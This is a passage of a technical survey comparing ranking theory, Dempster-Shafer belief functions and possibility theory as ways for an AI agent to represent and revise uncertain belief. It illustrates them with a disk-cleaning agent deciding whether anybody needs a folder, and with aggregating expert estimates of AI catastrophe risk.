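| Forecasts are always right | 7 | 6 | −11 |
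| The forecast was rain for both days | −2 | 13 | 11 |

After Monday, Sophia is much surer of what she heard than of forecasts in general, so on Tuesday she stops trusting forecasts. She then has no reason to expect rain on Wednesday and goes back to expecting sun.

In *A Survey of Ranking Theory*, Spohn (2009) says he borrowed the update rule from Richard Jeffrey, who had devised a version of conditionalization for uncertain evidence. Jeffrey's rule can also undo a change as long as no probability has reached 0 or 1, so a careful Bayesian agent could also undo its update on the employee's complaint. Ranks add a state between high probability and irrevocable certainty, in which the agent takes something to be true but can still give it up.

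An agent that gives a hypothesis an infinite rank can't later come to believe it, just as it couldn't if it had given the hypothesis a probability of zero. No prior can give positive probability to every point on a continuous scale, but Huber notes that a ranking function can give a finite rank to every consistent proposition, however many possibilities there are. An agent can therefore always avoid giving consistent propositions infinite ranks, as the ranking version of Cromwell's rule requires, though it still can't rank a hypothesis it has never formulated.

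The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has raised a more awkward problem, which also affects the Bayesian rules. Before the complaint, whether this employee mixes up folder names is independent of whether anybody needs the folder. Spohn's rule preserves that independence, so if the agent later discovers that the employee does mix up names, its belief that somebody needs the folder doesn't weaken, although it should. In the example, the agent recovered only because the retraction came in as new evidence with the right firmness. Huber has defended both ranking theory and Bayesianism against the objection. The earlier precaution of recording only that somebody made a claim also helps, because later news about the employee can then affect what the agent infers from the complaint.

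### Conjunctions and the lottery paradox

A ranking agent's beliefs are always consistent. "A or not-A" has rank 0, and that rank is the smaller of κ(A) and κ(not-A), so the agent can't disbelieve both. Its beliefs are also closed under conjunction. If it believes A and believes B, then not-A and not-B both have positive ranks. The rank of "not-A or not-B" is the smaller of these, so it is also positive, and the agent believes "A and B".

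Huber proved a counterpart to the Dutch book theorem. Under certain assumptions, an agent's beliefs, including its conditional beliefs, stay consistent and logically closed through any finite series of experiences if and only if its grades of disbelief form a ranking function and it updates them by the ranking rules. The theorem supports using ranks only if the agent needs consistent and closed beliefs, and Huber includes that condition in the argument.

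The same proof works if belief requires a rank above some higher threshold. Raidl and Rott, in *Threshold-based belief change*, show that most AGM postulates still hold with the higher threshold, but Preservation fails. Preservation requires that evidence compatible with an agent's beliefs never destroys any of them. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent starts with its original ranks and believes a claim only if the claim's negation has a rank above 3. It believes that the folder doesn't hold legal records, because the possibility that it does has rank 5, but it has no belief about whether anybody needs the folder. If it then learns that somebody does, the rank of legal records falls to 3, and the agent stops believing that the folder doesn't hold them, even though the evidence was compatible with its beliefs.

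Defining belief as high probability breaks closure under conjunction, as Henry Kyburg's 1961 lottery paradox shows. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and an agent believes whatever has a probability above 0.99. For each ticket, the agent believes that it will lose, since the probability of that is 0.999. If its beliefs were closed under conjunction, it would also believe that every ticket will lose, which it knows to be false. Any higher threshold below 1 fails in the same way with a larger lottery. A threshold of 1 avoids the paradox, but then the agent can never revise a belief by conditionalization.

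A ranking agent avoids the lottery paradox by having no opinion about whether any particular ticket will win. If it believed of every ticket that the ticket would lose, the minimum rule would make it believe that the lottery has no winner. An agent that knows there is a winner and treats the tickets alike must therefore assign rank 0 to each ticket's winning. But it then has the same attitude to a ticket whether the lottery has three tickets or a million.

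The minimum rule can do more harm when the agent hasn't been told that it is in a lottery. Suppose the agent must decide about 1,000 folders, and for each one the proposition that somebody needs it has rank 2. Under the minimum rule, the proposition that somebody needs at least one of them also has rank 2, so the agent is as sure that nobody needs any of the folders as it is that nobody needs a particular one. If each folder had an independent 0.1 percent chance of being needed, the chance that somebody needs at least one would be 63 percent.

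In a chapter also called *Ranking Theory*, Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn acknowledge that such paradoxes have led other philosophers to give up closure, but they keep it as a basic requirement. Spohn argues that somebody who believes A and believes B but doesn't believe "A and B" hasn't understood the word "and". He may well be right about what belief means, but an agent about to delete 1,000 folders needs to know how the risks add up, and it can't work that out from the ranks alone.

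### Where the numbers come from

Huber explains the difference between disbelieving something to degree 5 and to degree 4 by counting sources. The rank of a proposition is the smallest number of independent, minimally reliable sources whose reports would make the agent stop disbelieving it. In the folder example, two such reports would end the agent's disbelief that somebody needs the folder. Real sources are rarely independent or equally reliable, so these units are idealized. In *Belief Revision II*, Huber (2013) leaves open whether such counts define ranks or only measure them.

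Hild and Spohn's *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* (2008) gives a second answer, which derives ranks from what an agent believes after giving up various beliefs one after another. Contraction, the giving up of a belief, suits this purpose because it needs no number from the agent. Giving up a belief in A moves A to a firmness of 0, where the agent believes neither A nor not-A.

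Single contractions reveal only the order of the ranks. If the agent gives up "A and B" and drops A, it held A no more firmly than B. A series of contractions reveals which of two gaps between ranks is larger. Suppose there are five kinds of folder, with ranks that an observer can't see. The agent gives up three beliefs in this order: that the folder holds neither backups nor legal records, that it holds neither program files nor customer data, and that it holds neither legal records nor customer data.

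| Contents | Hidden rank | After the first contraction | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backups | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal records | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Program files | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer data | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first two contractions lower the ranks of backups and program files to 0 and leave the gaps above them intact. The third lowers the smaller of the remaining two ranks to 0. The agent still disbelieves that the folder holds legal records but no longer disbelieves that it holds customer data, so the observer can infer that the gap between legal records and backups was larger than the gap between customer data and program files.

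Enough comparisons of this kind fix every rank except for the choice of unit, so doubling all the ranks would describe the same agent. The record has to obey certain laws, which Spohn (2007) lists in full in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*. One is that if two disbelieved propositions can't both be true, the order in which the agent gives up its disbelief in them makes no difference, though the order can matter in other cases.

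This result answers the charge that the numbers are meaningless, but it would be hard to use on a real AI system. The theorem requires a rich supply of propositions, including several with the same rank and enough others to match any gap between ranks. It also requires an agent whose contractions follow the laws, and nothing guarantees that a trained neural network's would. The unit is also arbitrary, so one agent's firmness of 4 needn't equal another's. Spohn compares this to the problem of comparing utilities between people. Two agents would need to agree on a unit before pooling their evidence.

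### Are ranks just rough probabilities?

Ranks behave much like the logarithms of probabilities. If each step in rank stands for a factor of ten, ranks of 0, 2 and 5 correspond to probabilities of roughly 1, 0.01 and 0.00001. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding ranks, and dividing probabilities corresponds to subtracting ranks, which explains the formula for conditional ranks. Adding probabilities corresponds to taking the minimum rank, because 0.01 plus 0.00001 is about 0.01.

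The last step is only an approximation, and it fails when there are many possibilities. A thousand possibilities, each a hundredth as probable as the leading one, are together ten times as probable as that one, but the minimum rule still gives the whole group a rank of 2. The correspondence becomes exact only if each step in rank stands for an infinitely large factor in probability.

Spohn rejects this reading. If the factor is infinite, a believed proposition has a probability infinitely close to 1. He would bet his life on such a proposition, but not on most of the things he believes. If the factor is finite, belief is just high probability and the lottery paradox returns. The translation also fails for a few theorems, including some about conditional independence. Spohn recommends developing the two theories separately until someone convincingly explains how they are related.

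The argument from what he would bet on concerns human belief, so a designer could ignore it. But a designer needs some link between ranks and frequencies to predict how often an agent's beliefs will be false, and the order-of-magnitude reading is the obvious candidate. An agent also needs a rule for using ranks to choose actions.

Ranks are worst at representing statistical evidence. Suppose an audit finds that people need 200 of 1,000 folders. An agent that disbelieves neither "needed" nor "not needed" about the next folder gives both a rank of 0, and it would do the same if the audit had found that people need 400.

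Weak evidence that accumulates is also a problem for ranking theory. With the probabilities used earlier for the disk-cleaning agent, a quiet week, in which the folder isn't opened, is 2.25 times as likely if nobody needs the folder, and a complaint is 100 times as likely if somebody does. If one rank stands for a factor of 100, a complaint counts as one rank and a quiet week rounds to zero, so even a year of quiet weeks has no effect. If one rank stands for a factor of 2.25, the quiet weeks add up properly, but three possibilities at rank 1 are then together more probable than a single one at rank 0, and the agent still believes the single one. Fractional ranks would let the quiet weeks add up, but the agent could still believe a possibility that is less probable than its alternatives combined.

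Ranks are better suited to laws without exceptions. Bruno de Finetti showed that an agent whose probabilities ignore the order of repeated trials behaves as if it were uncertain about an underlying frequency, which it learns from experience. Spohn showed similarly that a suitable ranking function converges on the true deterministic law. The broken access log follows such a law because it never shows an opening, while a folder that people open about one week in five does not.

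Ranking theory and probability theory can also be combined. A ranked probability attaches an ordinary probability distribution to each rank. The agent uses the distribution at rank 0, and if evidence rules out everything there, it moves to the distribution at the next rank. Updating a ranked probability yields another ranked probability, so the agent can recover from repeated surprises and still represent frequencies such as 20 percent. Spohn grants that this is formally powerful but doubts that it captures belief, because it again equates belief with probability 1. That may not matter much for an AI agent, and ranked probabilities look more useful than ranks alone.

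### Computing with ranks

Pearl's System Z, from 1990, computes ranks from rules that hold normally but allow exceptions, so designers of reasoning systems don't have to pick the ranks by hand. Suppose an agent has three rules: old folders are normally useless, archives are normally old, and archives are normally needed. The third conflicts with the first two, so System Z treats the rules about archives as more specific and gives violations of them a higher rank. An old archive that somebody needs breaks only the general rule and has rank 1, while an old archive that nobody needs breaks a specific rule and has rank 2. If the agent learns only that a folder is old, it believes that the folder is useless. If it then learns that the folder is an archive, it believes instead that the folder is needed.

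A later method, c-representations, gives each rule its own penalty and adds up the penalties for the rules that a possibility breaks. A related method, c-revision, changes an existing ranking function to fit new information while preserving the relations between conditional beliefs as far as possible. All the changes in the folder example are c-revisions. Researchers first focused on accepting new beliefs. In 2017, Kern-Isberner, Bock and colleagues extended the approach to giving up one belief after another, so the same method can now handle both revision and contraction. This matters for an agent that has to withdraw conclusions as often as it adds them.

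The number of possibilities still doubles with every yes-or-no question the agent considers. Bayesian networks reduce the computation for probabilities by recording which variables directly depend on which, so a program can work with small groups of variables at a time. Spohn and others showed that ranks obey the same basic laws of conditional independence, so the same networks work for ranks if minimums replace sums and sums replace products.

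## Belief functions and evidence about sets of possibilities

Suppose somebody has seen three faces of a six-sided die. One has a star, two are blank, and each of the other three could be either. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses this die to distinguish belief, plausibility and probability. At least one of the six faces has a star, so rolling a star has a belief of 1/6. As many as four faces could have stars, so rolling a star has a plausibility of 4/6. Somebody who has to name a single probability might generalize from the visible faces and say 1/3.

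The two technical terms come from Shafer, whose 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* built on work by the statistician Arthur Dempster. Their theory uses numbers from 0 to 1, as probability theory does, but lets an agent assign them directly to sets of possibilities.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function m gives each set of possibilities a weight of at least 0, and the weights sum to 1. The mass on a set is the evidence that supports the set as a whole without supporting any smaller part of it. For the die, the mass is 1/6 on {star}, 2/6 on {blank} and 3/6 on {star, blank}. The last of these comes from the three unseen faces, and nothing forces the agent to divide it between the two outcomes. Belief and plausibility are then two ways of adding up the mass:

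Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over every set B that lies wholly inside A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over every set B that overlaps A.

The belief in A, Bel(A), is the total mass of evidence that implies A, and the plausibility of A, Pl(A), is the total mass of evidence that doesn't contradict it, so Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not-A). If all the mass is on single possibilities, belief and plausibility are equal and the agent has an ordinary probability distribution.

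An agent that knows nothing puts all its mass on the set of all possibilities. Every proposition that could be true or false then has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. This deals with Shafer's example of life around Sirius, because "life" gets the same two numbers however finely the agent divides the alternatives. It also distinguishes the two disk-cleaning agents from the start of the report. For the proposition that somebody needs the folder, the agent with an audit has a belief and a plausibility of 0.2, while the agent with no evidence has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

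Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, argues that an agent with no evidence favoring any possibility must give each one zero belief. In the paper's example, three sheets of paper, A, B and C, each have a proposition on them. Exactly one proposition is true, and the agent can't read any of them. By symmetry, it should believe in each to the same degree, x. It also has no reason to believe in "A or B" more than in C, so that belief is x too. But the belief in "A or B" must be at least the sum of the beliefs in A and in B, so x is at least 2x, which is possible only if x = 0. A Bayesian would reject the claim that "A or B" deserves no more belief than C, since "A or B" covers two sheets and C covers one.

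Mass most naturally comes from sources that may be unreliable. In another of Smets's examples, a witness whom the agent considers 0.7 reliable says that a killer was male. A Bayesian who starts with a probability of 0.5 for "male" adds half of the remaining 0.3 to 0.7 to get 0.85. Smets puts 0.7 on "male" and leaves 0.3 on the whole set of possibilities, because an unreliable witness provides no information about the killer's sex. If the only male suspects are Phil and Tom, and Phil turns out to be innocent, the 0.7 moves to Tom.

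### Combining two pieces of evidence

To combine two mass functions, an agent multiplies their masses pair by pair and assigns each product to the overlap of the two sets. Some pairs have no overlap. Dempster's rule discards their products and scales up the others to sum to 1:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C) / (1 − K), over every B and C whose overlap is exactly A.

Here K, the conflict, is the total of the discarded products.

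Suppose a folder could hold temporary files, backups, program files or legal records. After scanning the file names, an agent assigns a mass of 0.7 to temporary files and 0.3 to "temporary files or backups". Then an employee complains that somebody needs the folder, which would rule out temporary files. Such complaints concern the right folder 60 percent of the time, so the agent assigns 0.6 to the other three types together and 0.4 to the whole set. These masses match a worked example in lecture slides from NC State (2022), which uses abstract symbols instead of folder contents.

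| | Complaint is about this folder (0.6) | Complaint is about another folder (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary files (0.7) | No overlap: 0.42 | Temporary files: 0.28 |
| Temporary files or backups (0.3) | Backups: 0.18 | Temporary files or backups: 0.12 |

The conflict is 0.42. Dividing the other products by 1 − 0.42 = 0.58 gives 0.483 for temporary files, 0.310 for backups and 0.207 for "temporary files or backups". The belief that somebody needs the folder is therefore 0.310, and its plausibility is 0.310 + 0.207 = 0.517. Before the complaint, the belief was 0 and the plausibility was 0.3.

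A courtroom case in Lohn's brief shows the reason for the division. Mrs. Peacock, who is 80 percent reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Miss Scarlett, who is 75 percent reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one killer, they can't both be reliable, so the jury should discard that combination, which has a probability of 0.60. This leaves 0.20 for Peacock alone being reliable, 0.15 for Scarlett alone and 0.05 for neither. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt and 0.375 in Plum's, with 0.125 left uncommitted. The rescaling is ordinary conditionalization, applied to probabilities about the witnesses' reliability instead of probabilities about the crime.

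Dempster's rule requires the pieces of evidence to be independent. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer says this means that the chances of the sources being reliable must be independent of each other, and that there must be no systematic bias in how their reports interact. If two employees complain independently, each with reliability 0.6, the belief that somebody needs the folder is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If the second employee is only repeating the first, the belief should stay at 0.6. An agent that uses the rule to combine several copies of one rumor, as if they were independent, will soon be nearly certain that the rumor is true.

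### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to the rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory. His example is reproduced in the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Neutrosophy*. Two doctors agree that a patient has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumor. The first gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumor. The second gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumor. They overlap only on the tumor, where the product of their values is 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict, so the rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 and gives the tumor a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) points out that any positive values in place of 0.01 would also give the tumor full belief.

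One explanation is that the problem lies in the inputs. The first doctor put no mass on concussion or on any set that includes it, which ruled it out completely. The second ruled out meningitis in the same way. If both are right, only a tumor is left. A Bayesian who multiplied the same numbers as independent likelihoods would reach the same conclusion, since Dempster's rule reduces to that calculation when all the mass is on single possibilities.

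Another explanation is that the example wrongly treats the doctors as perfectly reliable. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) attributes the odd result to using the rule where its assumptions fail, and describes the usual remedy, discounting. The analyst multiplies a source's masses by its reliability and moves the remainder to the whole set. Treating each doctor as 99 percent reliable is enough to remove the paradox, since Dempster's rule then gives about 0.49 to meningitis, 0.49 to concussion and 0.015 to a tumor.

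Critics who blame Dempster's rule itself aren't satisfied. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* raises the question of what an analyst should do when nobody has assessed the sources, or when the sources are equally reliable and a decision can't wait. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) adds a case in which the second doctor's opinion has no effect on the result, whatever the level of conflict.

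In the folder example, the scan put all its mass on temporary files and backups, so legal records have a plausibility of zero. Suppose a company lawyer who is right 90 percent of the time then writes that the folder holds legal records. The agent puts 0.9 on legal records and 0.1 on the whole set. The 0.9 conflicts entirely with the scan, so the rule discards it, and rescaling restores exactly the masses from the scan. If the lawyer were infallible, the conflict would be 1 and the rule would require division by zero.

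Zero plausibility is therefore as permanent as zero probability, so belief functions are no better than Bayesian updating at correcting a false certainty. They do make it easy to avoid one, because an agent can leave some mass on the whole set, which keeps every possibility open without listing or weighing them. If 1 percent of the scan's mass had been on the whole set, the lawyer's message would have raised the belief in legal records to about 0.08, and a second, independent message to about 0.50.

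### Other ways to handle conflict

Several other rules begin with the same products and differ in where they put the conflict. For Zadeh's doctors they give very different results.

| Rule | Where the conflict goes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Shared in proportion among the surviving sets | Tumor 1 |
| Yager | The whole set | Tumor 0.0001; any of the three 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | The union of the two sets that clash | Meningitis or concussion 0.9801; meningitis or tumor 0.0099; concussion or tumor 0.0099; tumor 0.0001 |
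| Smets | The empty set | Tumor 0.0001; contradiction 0.9999 |

Dubois and Prade's answer, that one of the two doctors is right, is probably closest to what a sensible colleague would conclude. But with their rule or Yager's, unlike Dempster's, an agent's beliefs can depend on the order in which it combines the evidence. Suppose it receives three reports that it takes as certain, "needed", "not needed" and "needed". If it combines the first two, it becomes totally ignorant, and the third then makes it certain that somebody needs the folder. If it combines the two matching reports first, it becomes certain that somebody needs the folder, and the remaining report then makes it totally ignorant.

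Smets's version also allows evidence to be combined in any order, and it records how badly the sources disagree. He says the mass on the empty set can measure conflict among the sources or indicate that the truth isn't among the possibilities the agent considered. The second interpretation is attractive for safety because it would give a misspecified agent a built-in warning. But Shafer observes that conflict also builds up in ordinary use as evidence accumulates. If each of 20 honest but imperfect reports moved a fifth of the remaining mass to the empty set, 99 percent would end up there. A designer would need to know how much conflict is normal before treating it as an alarm. The broken access log wouldn't trigger such an alarm by itself, because a log that never shows an opening doesn't contradict the belief that nobody needs the folder.

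### Expert estimates of AI catastrophe

Lohn applies the theory to experts' estimates of the risk that AI causes a catastrophe. He proposes describing each opinion with three numbers, for certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. In one study, a group of skeptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. If a stated probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two, both groups could be equally certain that the catastrophe will happen, at 0.0005. They would then differ only in their certainty that it won't, 0.4995 for the skeptics and 0.0015 for the concerned group, and in their ignorance, 0.5 for the skeptics and 0.998 for the concerned group. We would have to ask the groups to know whether they meant this.

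Combining such opinions is risky because the same two figures can produce a belief above both experts' or far below both, depending on what the rest of each opinion represents. With Lohn's figures, two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 0.32 and a plausibility of 1. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, belief and plausibility are both 0.042. In that second case, Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

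Lohn accepts that the different techniques give such varied results, and that this is an important shortcoming. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. This advice doesn't depend on any of the rules. When experts have read the same articles, their opinions aren't independent evidence, so he recommends combining them with logarithmic pooling, a kind of weighted averaging.

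### Two readings of the same numbers

Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, traced many of the theory's paradoxes to a confusion between two readings of a belief function. In the first, the function is a generalized probability, and Bel(A) and Pl(A) are the lowest and highest probabilities of A across a set of distributions that the agent considers. In the second, the function represents the weight of a body of evidence, which an agent can add to whatever else it knows.

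For example, the employee's complaint by itself puts 0.6 on "somebody needs the folder" and 0.4 on the whole set. Read as a generalized probability, this means that the probability that somebody needs the folder is at least 0.6, whereas read as evidence, it means that the agent should raise its previous probability. Suppose an audit had already shown that people need 20 percent of such folders. Combining the audit and the complaint by Dempster's rule gives 0.20/0.52, or about 0.38. This is a sensible answer if the complaint is treated as evidence, but a mistake if it is treated as a bound on the probability, because 0.38 is below the complaint's lower bound of 0.6.

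The two readings also require different rules for learning that a proposition B is true. Dempster's rule keeps the part of each set that lies inside B and moves all of the set's mass there. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, instead conditionalize every distribution in the set and take the new extremes, which gives

Bel(A given B) = Bel(A and B) / (Bel(A and B) + Pl(not-A and B)).

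They compare the rules on an old puzzle. One of three prisoners, a, b and c, has been chosen at random to receive a pardon, and the other two will be executed. Prisoner a persuades the jailer to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the jailer truthfully names b. If c has the pardon, the jailer had to name b. If a has it, the jailer could have named either b or c, and nobody knows how he would choose. If he would name b with probability q in that case, the probability that a has the pardon is q/(1 + q). This is 1/3 if the jailer picks at random, but it can be anything from 0 to 1/2 depending on q.

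Fagin and Halpern's rule gives this range. Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of 1/2, so the range shrinks to a single value. This happens because the rule moves all the mass for "a has the pardon" to the case where the jailer names b, as if he were certain to name b whenever he could. An agent that treated the result as bounds on a probability would think it had a precise figure when it had learned almost nothing.

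Under Fagin and Halpern's rule, an agent that updates on two facts one after the other can end up with different beliefs depending on the order. This happens because a belief function records only the lowest and highest probability of each event across a set of distributions. It loses other information, such as that two events are equally probable in every distribution. The agent can avoid the problem by keeping the whole set, as imprecise probability does.

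### Pearl's objections and the replies

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), Pearl argued that belief functions measure the wrong thing. He interpreted Bel(A) as the probability that the evidence proves A. An engineer testing a circuit wants to know the probability that a component is faulty, which may be much higher than the probability that the evidence proves it faulty.

Pearl illustrates the danger with a bet about a sandwich. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul reasons that he has a 50 percent chance whichever sandwich Mary made. But the belief function gives him a belief of 0 in winning, because the result of the toss alone can't prove that he wins. If he learned which sandwich it was, his belief would rise to 1/2, whether it was ham or turkey. Someone who acted on such beliefs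 would pay for information that couldn't affect the bet, and an AI agent that did this would fail the test against exploitation.

Pearl's other main complaint is that belief functions handle rules with exceptions badly. Suppose B has certainty 0.9 if A is true and 0.7 if A is false. By common sense, the belief in B should be at least 0.7. Practitioners usually encode the first rule as a mass of 0.9 on "not-A or B" and the second as a mass of 0.7 on "A or B". Neither statement implies B by itself, but the two together do, so the belief in B is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Much of an agent's general knowledge consists of such rules, including the disk-cleaning agent's assumption that useless folders usually go unopened.

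Shafer replies that belief functions are for cases where the probability Pearl asks for doesn't exist. He imagines a witness called Betty, who tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. He knows that 90 percent of witnesses like her are reliable, which supports a belief of 0.9 that the tree fell. He has no comparable record of trees falling on his car, and he prefers not to make up a probability for it. He also denies that his belief is a lower bound on a probability, because he thinks no such probability exists. He says Dempster's rule doesn't apply to the prisoners' case, because the jailer always avoids naming the man who asks, which biases the information. Bayesians who condition only on "b will be executed", and ignore how the jailer came to say it, also get 1/2.

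This defends the rule well but should worry a designer, who would have to recognize such bias in advance. Shafer's test is whether the link between evidence and conclusion belongs to the particular case, as with Betty's testimony, or holds permanently. Pearl, in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, finds this distinction hard to define and apply. He also imagines 1,000 jailers, who know nothing of each other, all naming the same prisoner. Their agreement would strongly suggest that the other man was never available to be named, yet Dempster's rule still gives 1/2.

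In Smets's transferable belief model, belief functions don't rest on probabilities at all. An agent holds its beliefs as masses and converts them into betting probabilities only when it has to act. This answers the objection that nobody should bet on Bel directly, though Pearl notes that the conversion doesn't guarantee the agent will obey the sure-thing principle.

Smets and Pearl also disagreed about three possible killers, each of whom independently chooses a gun with probability 0.2 and a knife otherwise. Somebody will pick one of the three by an unknown method. Smets's model gives a belief of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 that the murder weapon will be a gun, because a gun is certain only if all three choose guns. Smets defended the figure by imagining that whoever picks the killer sees the weapons first and prefers knives. Pearl answered that we might know that the killer is picked before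 anybody chooses a weapon. The probability of a gun is then 0.2 however the killer is picked, and Pearl doubted that Smets's model could express that knowledge.

Pearl's argument is stronger for general knowledge, while Shafer's case is strongest for reports from sources whose reliability is roughly known. Pearl also saw a use for belief functions for such reports, as a way to record evidence before converting it into likelihoods. For example, a complaint with a reliability of 0.6 becomes a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 in favor of "needed". More recently, Smith (2022) argues that belief functions are better than sets of probabilities at making degrees of belief fit the evidence.

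### The cost of computing with sets

A probability distribution over n possibilities needs n numbers, but a mass function may need one for every non-empty set of possibilities, which is 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. There are 15 such sets for four kinds of folder, more than a million for 20 kinds, and more than a billion for 30. With 20 possibilities, multiplying the masses for every pair of sets would take about a trillion steps.

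Most evidence is much simpler than that. An agent needs to store only the sets that have some mass, and a typical report has two. *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) calls these focal sets. Their number can still double with each new report, so ten reports may produce 1,024 focal sets. An algorithm called the fast Möbius transform converts the masses to a form in which combining them takes one multiplication per set. This cuts the trillion steps to tens of millions, but the number of sets still grows exponentially. When a problem involves many variables, an agent can arrange them in a Markov tree and combine evidence within small groups, much as in a Bayesian network.

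Random sampling avoids listing the sets. In each trial, the program randomly treats each source as reliable or unreliable, according to its probability of being reliable, and checks what the reliable sources jointly imply. It discards trials that end in contradiction, and the belief in A is the share of the remaining trials that imply A. This works well for the scan and the complaint, where the program discards 42 percent of trials. For Zadeh's doctors, it would discard 9,999 trials in 10,000, and Shafer warns that conflict tends to grow with the size of the problem.

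Pearl favored the least computationally demanding method, in which the agent keeps only the plausibility of each single possibility, multiplies these numbers as evidence arrives, and finally multiplies by a prior. For 20 possibilities, it stores 20 numbers instead of about a million, and the result is exactly what Dempster's rule would give with the same prior. But the method requires a prior, and the single probability distribution it produces doesn't show how much of the agent's opinion came from evidence.

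## Possibility theory and protection against false confidence

In possibility theory, as in Pearl's shortcut for belief functions, an agent stores one number per outcome instead of one per set of outcomes. It rates an event by the most possible outcome in it, not by adding up the numbers. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade published the first book on the theory in 1988, following a suggestion by Zadeh.

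### Possibility and necessity

A possibility distribution π gives each outcome a number from 0, for an outcome the agent rules out, to 1, for an outcome that nothing counts against. At least one outcome must have a possibility of 1. The possibility Π and the necessity N of an event A are then

Π(A) = the largest π(w) among the outcomes w in A

N(A) = 1 − Π(not-A).

It follows that Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)). An agent is certain of an event only to the extent that it finds the alternatives impossible. Possibility is the special case of plausibility in which the focal sets are nested.

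Suppose a folder holds temporary files, backups or legal records, and somebody needs the folder unless the files are temporary. The table compares three agents. One knows that a fair three-way draw decided the contents, one knows nothing about them, and one has scanned the file names and assigned possibilities of 1, 0.4 and 0.1 to the three outcomes.

| Event | Fair draw: probability | Ignorance: necessity, possibility | After the scan: necessity, possibility |
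|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 0.33 | 0, 1 | 0.6, 1 |
| Backups | 0.33 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.4 |
| Legal records | 0.33 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |
| Somebody needs the folder | 0.67 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.4 |

The agent that knows about the draw thinks it twice as probable that somebody needs the folder as that nobody does, while the ignorant agent makes no such comparison. But possibility theory can't represent the fair draw differently from ignorance. At least one outcome must have a possibility of 1, so an agent that treats all three outcomes alike must give each a possibility of 1, just as an ignorant agent does.

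Taking the maximum also means that, like ranks, possibilities can't show how small risks add up across many folders.

### Conditioning by minimum and by product

Suppose the agent that scanned the folder learns for certain that somebody needs the folder. The possibility of temporary files drops to 0. No remaining outcome has a possibility of 1, so the agent has to raise at least one of them. Jin and Thielscher set out the two main methods in *Reinforcement Belief Revision*. Minimum-based conditioning raises the most possible remaining outcome to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Product-based conditioning divides every remaining possibility by the possibility of the evidence, which here is 0.4. Both methods raise backups to 1, but legal records stay at 0.1 under the minimum-based method and rise to 0.25 under the product-based method.

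The minimum rule uses only the order of the degrees, so labels such as "barely possible" would work as well as numbers. The product rule needs a scale with meaningful ratios because it preserves them, as when backups are four times as possible as legal records. If each degree of possibility is 10 to the power of minus a rank, the product rule is the same as the subtraction rule for conditional ranks.

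The coarser scale can erase distinctions between outcomes when evidence is uncertain. If the agent instead accepts, with a certainty of 0.95, a manager's note that nobody needs the folder, any outcome in which somebody does need it can have a possibility of at most 0.05. The minimum rule gives both backups and legal records 0.05, so the agent can no longer tell which was more possible. The product rule gives them 0.05 and 0.0125, which keeps their order.

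Both rules also cover evidence with a possibility of 0, where Bayes' rule gives 0/0. In that case, every outcome compatible with the evidence gets a possibility of 1, so the agent starts again from ignorance about which of them is true. However, an outcome with a possibility of 0 stays at 0 if the evidence is also compatible with an outcome whose possibility is above 0.

### What the degrees measure

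Spohn complains that nobody has made clear what a degree of possibility is a degree of. He says Dubois and Prade cared more about computation than interpretation, so the theory has no clear way to measure these degrees and no clear guidance on how to define conditional possibility. The theory has two conditioning rules, which supports his point about conditional possibility. He also thinks the theory's roots in fuzzy logic led to a confusion of vagueness with uncertainty. For example, whether Konstanz is a town or a city is unclear because the words are vague, and no further information would settle it.

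The statistician Ryan Martin's work contains two possible answers. In *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025), an event's necessity is the most an agent would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event is true, and its possibility is the least the agent would accept to sell one. After the scan, for example, the agent would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket on temporary files. As long as some outcome has a possibility of 1, nobody can use these prices to guarantee that the agent loses money, at least while its evidence stays fixed. The second answer is that possibilities are upper bounds on probabilities, and the agent's belief state is the set of all probability distributions within those bounds.

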